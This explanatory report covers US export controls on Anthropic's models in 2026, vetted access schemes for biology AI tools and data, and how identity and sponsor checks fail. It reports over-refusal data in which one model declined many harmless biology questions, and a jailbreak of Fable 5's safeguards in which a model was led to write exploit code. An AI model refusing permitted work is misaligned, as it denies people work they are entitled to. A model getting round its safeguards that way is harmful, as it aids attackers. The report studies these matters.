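The first letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement also covered access by foreign persons inside the United States, known as deemed exports, so Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees there.

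Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos 5 at organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. The terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access now depended on whether a user's employer was approved rather than on the user's nationality, so an Indian engineer at a listed power company could use the model whatever visa she held. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

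*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but they still had to wait while Anthropic coordinated with the government on widening access. The government seems to have kept a say over who got Mythos 5 even though no legal order was in force.

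### How a nationality rule cut off everyone

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An AI company can usually see a customer's email address, payment details and rough location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped foreign nationals who were in the United States. A passport check would have identified American citizens but not permanent residents, who were also exempt. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not have checked them all that evening.

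It knew even less about people who used the model at work, since one business account can cover thousands of employees. US employers have to check that their staff may work in the country, so their personnel departments often know who is a citizen and who is on a visa. But the software that passes employees' requests to Claude seldom has that information. The National Law Review warned companies that foreign staff might be reaching the models through internal tools, sales platforms or AI agents, some of which switch to the newest model automatically.

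Suppose a software company in Denver has an internal tool that checks its engineers' code. The tool sends everything to Fable 5 from one server, through the company's single account.

| Where the request comes from | Did it need a licence under the order? |
|---|---|
| An American engineer in Denver | No |
| An Indian engineer in Denver with permanent residence | No |
| A Canadian engineer in Denver on a work visa | Yes |
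| A Polish contractor in Warsaw | Yes |
| An automatic check that runs every night, which the whole team reads | Unclear |

Anthropic would see five requests from one American company and could not tell them apart. The American company could screen users better by making each engineer log in to the tool and comparing the name with a personnel list. It would still have to decide what to do about the nightly check, because the order controlled access to the model but did not specify whether a foreign national could read an answer that nobody in particular had requested.

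Most companies would probably choose the much easier option of pointing the tool at Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover, and giving the whole team slightly worse help. Location is also easier to check than nationality. heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that American companies with international staff were applying strict geographical rules to Anthropic's models, and that JPMorgan Chase had cut off access for its employees in Hong Kong.

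### Who kept access and who lost it

Some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview because the order did not name it. Techzine reports that members were at first confused about which models the order covered. The public lost Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed to refuse most cyber work, while selected companies kept an older model used mainly to find flaws. Vetted users of Mythos 5 lost that model too, so a policy of trusting vetted users does not seem to explain the difference.

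ENISA heard on the day of the order that it would not get access. Bloomberg counted it among the organisations that lost the model, but ENISA had never had it. The Commission confirmed on 1 July that the invitation had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). The Commission said that export controls should not discriminate, and it raised the matter with both the White House and Anthropic.

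By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but waited more than three months for Mythos after Anthropic agreed in principle to give it access. The order can explain only part of this delay, because the controls lasted 18 days and ENISA was still waiting well after they ended. A second Techzine article describes months of dispute over what ENISA would be allowed to do with the model, and says it may use it only for defence. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version ENISA received, so ENISA's version may have stronger safeguards than the one Glasswing members use.

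*The Anthropic episode*, an essay published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, objects that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat. It denied the model to a French or British defender protecting a power grid while doing nothing about an American criminal. The government could reply that it has other laws for American criminals, and Executive Order 14409 does direct prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But that reply doesn't address the exclusion of allied defenders, whom a list of approved organisations could have included from the start.

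### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials later said that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

Anthropic disputed that the finding mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also argued that nobody could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw it.

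Two weeks after receiving Amazon's report, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. It said that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

If this is right, the order didn't keep anything in Amazon's report from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used Kimi instead. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The tests also covered only the flaws in the report, so they can't rule out that someone using the same technique on harder targets would have got more out of Fable 5 than out of Haiku. Anthropic says that government testers examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

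As a remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a programmer in Ohio with no connection to the dispute might get the weaker model more often than before.

Officials have not said publicly why a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards justified taking Mythos 5 from partners who were meant to have fewer safeguards, or how they chose the organisations on the June list. It is also unclear why the rule covered every country, when the part of the regulations that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in a few, such as China and Russia.

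### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach one of those intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for that fear, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

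The harder legal problem is that Claude's users receive only its answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, a user who never sees the model's weights has not received the model.

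Commerce could respond by citing the risk of distillation, in which someone asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Distillation transfers some of what a model can do, which gives some reason to bar a laboratory that sends millions of requests, but a much weaker reason to bar a Canadian engineer who asks for help with a bug. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology, but the order applied to the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

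Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which could leave the court with little to decide, as happened with Ron Fouchier's appeal over his bird flu paper.

### Government-approved access after June

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a public order. On 26 June, at the White House's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

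In late July the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was reportedly close to final. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could really decline. From October US officials also took part in admissions to Anthropic's top tier.

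The export rule that BIS issued in November restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this departs from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity is not an export. The rule depends on where the company is based, so a Chinese engineer employed by an American firm does not trigger it.

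The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule does not set terms for foreigners who use a hosted model such as Claude. Commerce could still try to restrict them by sending a company another letter, and might do so quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order before it went out and that the law did not require them to.

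## Vetted access to AI models and data for biology

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research, to answer advanced questions that its ordinary models may refuse, and offers it only to organisations it has vetted. Most other plans for vetted access in biology are still proposals. They differ on who should do the vetting and whether to restrict chatbots, specialised design tools or the data used to train those tools.

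### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model on 16 April for business customers in the United States. The drug companies Amgen and Moderna were among the first users. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

Most of the checks concern the organisation. OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, requires the organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, to make a named person accountable for safety, and to have procedures that stop its own staff from misusing the model. The person who submits the form shows a government ID. After approval, the organisation decides which of its staff need the model, much as a registered pathogen laboratory decides who needs to handle a biological agent.

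OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes vetting as the main safeguard for the version released in June. OpenAI trained that version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not add classifiers to block hazardous answers in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also monitors use and can revoke access, but by then the user may already have the answer.

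Approved customers do not get a much more capable model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved 53% of problems with experts' unpublished laboratory procedures and 63% of a broader set of research tasks, compared with 44% and 59% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on virology (51% against 54%), which OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. How much a laboratory loses when OpenAI turns it down therefore depends mainly on how often the ordinary model refuses its questions. Vaccine developers and virologists probably get more refusals than cancer researchers do.

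By late November OpenAI had divided access into two tiers, described in its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier work, and a limited number of its customers can also use the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review to move up to Research.

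Both tiers normally require a business contract with OpenAI. The head of a laboratory at a US university can apply without one through a separate academic plan, which includes some free places. OpenAI offers no such plan to universities outside the US. Researchers cannot apply as individuals.

OpenAI also vets organisations that want to use its general-purpose models for biology. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the organisation must put someone in charge of watching for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If somebody misuses its access and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the organisation has to pay, unless it is a government body that the law prohibits from agreeing to this. OpenAI can also end access at its sole discretion, and a small biotechnology firm might reasonably decide not to sign on these terms.

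### Access for biodefence

In May 2026 OpenAI created two further routes for people who work on preventing or responding to outbreaks, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI offers sponsored access to developers of defensive tools, such as tools that model epidemics or detect them early. It also gives access to selected agencies of the US government and its allies that have approved public health or biodefence missions.

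The announcement names four users:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that builds software for screening DNA orders.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on treatments and vaccines for new threats.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model in engineering proteins.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development and was responding to an Ebola outbreak at the time.

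Of the four named organizations, CEPI is the closest to an ordinary public health user. None is a health department that traces infections or tests patients, though OpenAI may have admitted such departments without naming them.

Small organisations and foreign applicants can apply to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free use of the model and gives priority to projects that will share their results widely. Applicants have to describe their security and access controls as well as their science. Rejected applicants can revise and resubmit, but OpenAI says it gets too many applications to give them detailed feedback, so a laboratory might not know whether to improve its security, its budget or its explanation of the project.

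### Which questions to refuse

The value of vetted access depends on what ordinary models refuse, which varies widely between models. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions and sorted them by who should get an answer.

| Set | Questions | What they ask about | Who should get an answer |
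|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A few topics with the greatest potential for mass harm, such as getting around controls on pathogens | No ordinary user, though biosecurity specialists could get access for testing models after extra vetting |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods that someone could misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified researchers |
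| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove material on the first set from their training data and train models to refuse questions about it. Material on the second set would stay in models that only verified researchers can use.

This division between filtering and vetting is sensible, since filtering suits only topics that almost no legitimate user needs. But a few defenders do need the filtered information. Someone who writes screening software for DNA companies has to know how an order might get past the software, and would have to learn this from colleagues or from restricted files like those IBBIS keeps.

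The researchers asked each model every question ten times, without jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the first two sets, the highest rate of any model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered over 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mainly about subjects close to the dangerous ones, so someone studying biosafety would run into these refusals more often than someone studying plant genetics.

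Safeguards can become stricter without blocking many more harmless questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions in its first test and 73.5% on 2 July, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Both companies had evidently changed something about how they served the models, and a researcher who relied on either model could have found it behaving differently from one month to the next.

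BioTIER did not test any accounts with vetted access. Its refusal score combines questions that models should not answer for ordinary users with questions that they should answer for verified researchers. A score of 96% may be right for the general public, but models should refuse far fewer questions in the second set when the user is a virologist whom the company has approved.

At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused only 5.6% of the risky questions. It answered 379 of the 398 in at least four of the ten attempts. Someone OpenAI rejects could therefore get answers to most of these questions from DeepSeek. The researchers checked whether a model supplied what the user asked for but not whether the answer was correct, so it is hard to say how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

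### How DNA companies check their customers

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have years of experience deciding who counts as a legitimate scientist. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that when an order does not resemble any pathogen or toxin, a careful company checks that the customer belongs to an institution.

When an order does resemble one, the company confirms the customer's identity, looks for evidence that they work in science, and asks about the project. It often also asks for documents showing that the institution is genuine and a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

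These checks depend on what the customer is buying as well as who they are. A university chemist might answer almost no questions to order a harmless gene, but need her biosafety officer's signature to order part of a toxin. An AI company that approves an account for a whole tier of access loses some of this precision. It could ask for more evidence when a user's requests become riskier, but waiting a few days for a signature would disrupt a chatbot conversation more than a DNA order.

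### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. The framework covers biological AI tools, programs trained on biological data to predict or design things such as the shape of a protein. They developed it through a workshop in September 2025 and interviews with scientists, funders and biosecurity experts, but nobody has yet tested the whole framework in use.

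The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. The checks on a user depend on the level and on whether the user wants to download the model or only send requests to a hosted version.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
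| 2: low | Learns from proteins or genomes across many forms of life, with no laboratory tests of its results | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory results to confirm its predictions | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool |

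To choose a level, a developer first uses a list of scenarios for eight kinds of tool to consider how someone could misuse theirs. The level may then go up if the tool learns from new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment.

Hosting lowers the required check by one step because the host keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual use. For downloads at the two higher levels, the framework recommends a licence that prohibits sharing the model.

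The user checks are cumulative. To count as "identifiable, legitimate", a user needs a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for using the tool, the user also confirms their identity on a call or with official identification and provides some evidence of being a scientist, such as publications or an employer that does relevant work. To show a specific project, the user also needs evidence such as a grant, the institution's support, or a colleague who can confirm the plans.

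Google DeepMind offers two levels of access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. This arrangement seems to protect Google's business at least as much as the public, since it bars company scientists from downloading the weights even if they have excellent safety records.

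### What NTI proposes for poorer institutions

Carter and Butchello accept that the usual evidence of legitimacy favours rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. They suggest that applicants without the usual credentials could give a reasonable explanation instead, and that funders could pay for the computers that host the tools. Some of the people they interviewed also wanted a person to read applications, rather than leaving the decision to software, and wanted access to be free or cheap for everyone who qualifies.

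Hosting can make access fairer. A laboratory may be allowed to download a model but lack a machine that can run it or someone who can install it. A hosted version with a simple interface would be more useful to that laboratory, and the framework requires fewer checks for hosted access.

Relying on a "reasonable explanation" is harder to assess, since it lets the reviewer admit a good scientist with an unusual career but also refuse one from an unfamiliar country because something feels wrong. Automated checks would at least treat both scientists the same way. NTI wants transparent, consistently applied criteria but admits that decisions will depend on the reviewer's good faith. A record of refusals and the reasons for them would help show whether reviewers were using this discretion fairly.

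Vetted access also requires someone to review applicants, and a university team that built a tool with a three-year grant may be unable to do this after the grant ends and its members move on. Carter and Butchello therefore want shared platforms to handle access for many tools.

### Asking institutions to vouch for their scientists

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that the applicant's employer do most of the vetting. They argue that software cannot yet tell reliably whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so it makes more sense to ask whether the person designing it is trustworthy. They base their proposal on the "know your customer" rules under which banks check clients' identities and watch for money laundering.

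The scheme has three layers. First, a scientist applies through a research institution, which confirms who she is and vouches for what she plans to do. The company hosting the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts and turns away anyone on certain government lists, such as those of terrorist organisations. Second, software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. Third, the company monitors each user over time for activity that does not fit the stated purpose, and a person must review the case before the company suspends anyone.

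A match in the second layer only prompts someone to look further, so the layer doesn't conflict with what the proposal says about software, though it may seem to. A scientist developing a flu vaccine will produce designs that resemble parts of flu viruses, and a reviewer can let her carry on. Someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, would have to explain the same designs.

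An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tools could lose access for all its staff, which gives it a strong reason to check people properly. Companies would also share lists of people they had expelled, so that nobody could move to a competitor. However, if one company expelled a scientist by mistake, the others could deny them access too.

The scheme is weakest against an expert in the relevant field. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, the sender had an employer who would have vouched for him, and work on anthrax would have matched his stated purpose. Monitoring is better at catching people who lied about their research topic than people who described it truthfully but hid their intentions.

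Researchers without an institution could ask one to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet them, supervise their work and share the consequences of any misuse. Feldman and colleagues regard an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That inference may be too quick, because a university could have good reason to refuse someone it has no doubts about. It would gain little from sponsoring a stranger and could lose its own scientists' access.

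### A virologist in Hanoi

Suppose a laboratory in Hanoi that tests poultry for bird flu has only one virologist. She wants a tool that predicts which new strains might infect people. She has published two papers, both in Vietnamese, and uses a free email account because the laboratory doesn't have its own email addresses.

The tool would probably be at level 4 of NTI's framework. To use a hosted version, she must be identifiable and legitimate and have a reason to use it. Her email address would fail an automatic check, but she could explain her affiliation and point to the laboratory's entry on a government website. A video call could confirm who she is, and the laboratory's purpose would explain why she needs the tool. She would probably get access if a person read her application.

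She might prefer to download the model, perhaps because the government does not want her data sent abroad. She would then need to show that she has a specific project. Routine testing seldom has its own grant, but her director could confirm the work.

*Know Your Scientist* proposes that she apply through the laboratory, so the company would first consider whether it trusts the laboratory. The company might look for a biosafety committee, research funding from a government that imposes its own oversight, or a history of dealings with the laboratory. If the laboratory had none of these, her application could fail before anyone looked at her own record. A large university could sponsor her if it were willing to take responsibility for someone it does not employ.

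Once she had access, the software would often flag her results because they involved a dangerous virus, and a reviewer would see that studying it was her job. But if the poultry began dying of another virus that she had not mentioned in her application, studying it could look suspicious, and the company might withhold her results while it investigated. A quick way to update her stated purpose would help.

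NTI's approach suits the virologist better because it can judge her separately from her laboratory, but for most tools only she would be accountable for what she does once she has access. A company could combine the two approaches by accepting an institution's assurance about an applicant when it has one and checking the applicant directly when it does not.

She could also apply to OpenAI for free access through Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI would judge her laboratory's security as well as her project. Its academic plan excludes her because she does not work at a US university.

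### Five levels for pathogen data

Vetting the users of a biological AI tool achieves less if anyone can get the data to train another. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose restricting some new virus data before AI developers can obtain it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Check on the user | Examples of other controls |
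|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Records of use, limits on the amount of data requested |
| 2 | How animal viruses persist, avoid detection or move between species | Proof of identity | Hardware security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
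| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use | Work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | The same, with facial recognition |

Bloomfield and colleagues name these checks but don't specify what evidence a user would have to provide. They give more detail about the secure environments for the top two levels. A scientist would send her program to the protected data instead of taking a copy of the data, and reviewers could check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers study health records this way, though not for training large AI models.

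This leaves the scientist with no copy to pass on, but it may be frustrating to use. Someone training a model on the most hazardous data could not take away a copy of the model's weights, and anyone who wanted to try new software might have to wait for permission to install it.

Some experiments suggest that data controls could work. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two large biological models, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Further training on viruses that infect people made Evo 2 better at predicting them. This result, like the 80-dollar repair of a protein model, suggests that access to the data matters.

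But the levels are based on the assumption that measurements of what viruses do are much more useful to a model than genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses thrive. If that approach improves, the higher levels could restrict the wrong data. The proposal also doesn't restrict existing data, so its effect would depend on how quickly those data become outdated.

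### Deadlines and appeals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already controls access to individuals' genetic data, mainly to protect their privacy. Committees of NIH employees decide who may use it. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the committees can take months to decide, that some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary or obscure, and that appeals are difficult or impossible.

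In April 2025 the NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data. Scientists at these institutions are barred even if they have a good record and a harmless project. The Biosecurity Data Levels include no such list of countries. They would need other countries to adopt similar rules, because otherwise a scientist could publish restricted data from a country that has none.

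Bloomfield and colleagues propose a system meant to avoid the NIH's delays. Researchers would be guaranteed a response time when they classify new data or ask to use someone else's, and they could appeal to a neutral body. The proposal does not specify how many days a decision should take. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would also apply to companies and scientists without government funding. The board's separation from the NIH matters because the NIH funds much of the research it would otherwise regulate.

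The secure environments would be expensive, especially if they had enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared environment so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees covering part of its running costs. Fees that a drug company could easily afford could still exclude a public laboratory.

They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The virologist in Hanoi could then get the data quickly once many people were falling ill, but she would still need approval for it while testing poultry to prevent that outbreak.

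## How applicants can be verified, and how each check fails

The virologist in Hanoi and the hospital analyst could both send an AI company a passport. The company would then know their names, but not whether either does the work she describes. A sponsor can confirm where an applicant works, and published papers or reported software flaws suggest that she is competent. If she can show that she controls a server, she may well have authority to test it. Monitoring shows what she does once she has access.

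None of these checks proves what an applicant intends. An extortionist may have a valid passport, a job at a security company and credit for finding software flaws, and he may behave well for a year before misusing his access. The checks do make it harder for him to act anonymously.

The table shows which checks each earlier case relies on. A dash means a check plays little or no part. The 2012 plan for the bird flu papers is missing because nobody set up a way to check readers.

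| Regime | Identity and record | Affiliation | Competence | Authority or need | Conduct after admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Background investigation, citizenship | Sponsoring agency or contractor | – | Need to know | Continuous vetting |
| Pathogen registration | FBI check | Registered laboratory | Laboratory's judgement | Approved work | Inspections, inventories |
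| Export licences | Nationality, government lists | End user | – | Stated end use | Some checks on end users |
| DNA-screening data held by IBBIS | Identity | Institution, or a reason for having none | – | Stated use | Recipient's promise |
| Microsoft's early warnings | – | Company selling security products | Writes its own protections | Protects Microsoft's customers | Reports on how it used the data |
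| OpenAI's cyber programme | Identification | Employer, if an organisation applies | – | Description of work, legal attestations | Monitoring |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Identity or business check | Organisation, for higher tiers | Credited flaws, certified testers | Authority to test, for the top tier | Retained records |
| June 2026 order on Claude | Nationality | Listed employer, from 26 June | – | – | – |
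| GPT-Rosalind | ID of the person who submits the form | Vetted organisation | – | Legitimate research | Monitoring |

### Documents and faces

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US government's standard for checking identity. The checker first collects enough details to single out one person, then confirms that the person's documents are genuine and the details are correct. Finally, the checker confirms that the documents belong to the applicant, for example by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph.

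The standard has three levels. The lowest requires one piece of evidence, and matching the applicant's face by computer is optional. The middle level requires stronger evidence. The highest requires the applicant to attend in person, deal with a trained agent and give a biometric sample such as a fingerprint. The standard does not cover, at any level, whether she is suitable for what she wants to do.

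Software that inspects documents can meet the standard while accepting up to 10% of forgeries and rejecting up to 10% of genuine documents. The limits for matching faces are much tighter, at one wrong match in 10,000 and one wrong rejection in 100. But a good face match can't make up for a poor document check, because a forged document can carry the forger's photograph. The checker must also compare the applicant's details with the issuer's records or another reliable source.

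Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven document-checking systems in a US government test met the minimum standards for both catching forgeries and accepting genuine documents. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones. Face-matching systems did better, with 10 of 16 meeting the minimum standards. The test used documents from Maryland and California, so it is a poor guide to how these systems would handle a Vietnamese identity card.

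Applicants can also defeat a remote check with fabricated video. Temoshok and colleagues warn that all remote methods are vulnerable to this in some way, and that available protections do not cover every case. Meeting applicants in person avoids the problem, but a company with applicants in a hundred countries would need places to meet them.

Even a perfect identity check confirms only who applied for the account. Someone may later steal the account, or its owner may lend it to a colleague. A hardware security key makes theft harder, but the owner can lend the key too. Periodic face matches would limit lending, but they would interrupt users more often and create more biometric data to protect.

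### Employers, sponsors and front companies

A sponsor is useful only if it is a genuine organisation. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues asked 1,639 firms in 176 countries to set up companies anonymously, which international standards prohibit. A substantial number were willing, and firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed the rules less often than those in developing countries. A company's registration in a respectable country is therefore weak evidence of who is behind it.

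Banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers. To test this, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. In an abstract of an earlier version, Nielson (2021) called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk" and attributed this to staff following standard scripts. Reviewers at an AI company could likewise work through a form without considering whether the answers make sense together.

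Feldman and colleagues, who modelled their scheme for biological AI tools on banks' checks, concede that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. They are somewhat reassured that banks have ways to detect owners who hide behind complicated structures, but the experiments with shell companies are less encouraging. An AI company can ask who owns the applicant's employer, how long it has existed and which clients can confirm its work. These questions should stop a hastily invented company, but a patient intelligence service could prepare good answers.

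A genuine employer may still sign a form for someone it barely knows, which is a reason to threaten careless sponsors with the loss of their own access. The identity standard allows a narrower form of vouching, for applicants who lack the usual documents. The person who vouches must pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's, and the checker records the relationship between them. This leaves a record to follow if the claim proves false, but the person vouches only for the applicant's identity and circumstances, not her trustworthiness.

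A careful sponsor can also be wrong about someone it has trusted for years, as the Teixeira case showed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. The main protections are giving people only what their current task requires and having a second person approve the riskiest work.

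### Track records and control of a system

Published papers and credit for finding software flaws show skill, but a malicious expert can have them too. The record may also be someone else's, because the applicant shares a name with the real author or because a testing firm still advertises flaws found by someone who has left. To check, the company can write to the address on a paper or ask the software's maker who reported a flaw. A skilled user is less likely to cause an accident but can do more damage if she is malicious, so a strong record is not a good reason to skip the other checks.

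To check that the hospital analyst has authority over the records server, the AI company could ask the analyst to place a code on it. Website owners already do something similar to obtain the certificates that browsers use for secure connections. This check would stop the extortionist if he were still trying to get into the server, but not if he had already broken in.

Someone who controls a system may still lack permission to attack it. An employee with a grudge may run the server, and a hospital that rents its records system may need the supplier's consent. The AI company could ask for the owner's written approval and confirm it through a contact it found independently. It could then restrict the model to testing the approved server, which would also limit what an AI agent could do by mistake.

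### How errors add up

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access, 100 of them are malicious, and a check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but also refuses 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its error rates.

| Arrangement | Malicious users admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 4,995 |
| Two independent checks, and applicants must pass both | 1 | About 9,740 |
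| The same, but whatever fools the first check also fools the second | 10 | About 9,740 |
| One check, with an independent second check for anyone refused | 19 | About 250 |

With one check, the company refuses about 55 honest applicants for each malicious one it stops. A second check stops nine more malicious applicants but refuses about 4,745 more honest ones, or roughly 527 for each additional malicious one it stops.

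That result assumes the checks fail independently. If both rely on the same passport, and the ten malicious people who passed the first check used convincing stolen identities, the second check stops none of them but can still wrongly refuse thousands of honest people. Real pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. A company will usually gain more by calling the applicant's employer after a document check than by inspecting the document again.

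In the last row of the table, the second check serves as an appeal. It admits about 4,745 honest applicants and nine malicious ones whom the first check rejected. That might be a good trade-off for help with publicly known software flaws, since attackers may be able to get that help from an open-weight model anyway, but it would be a bad one for a tool that could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

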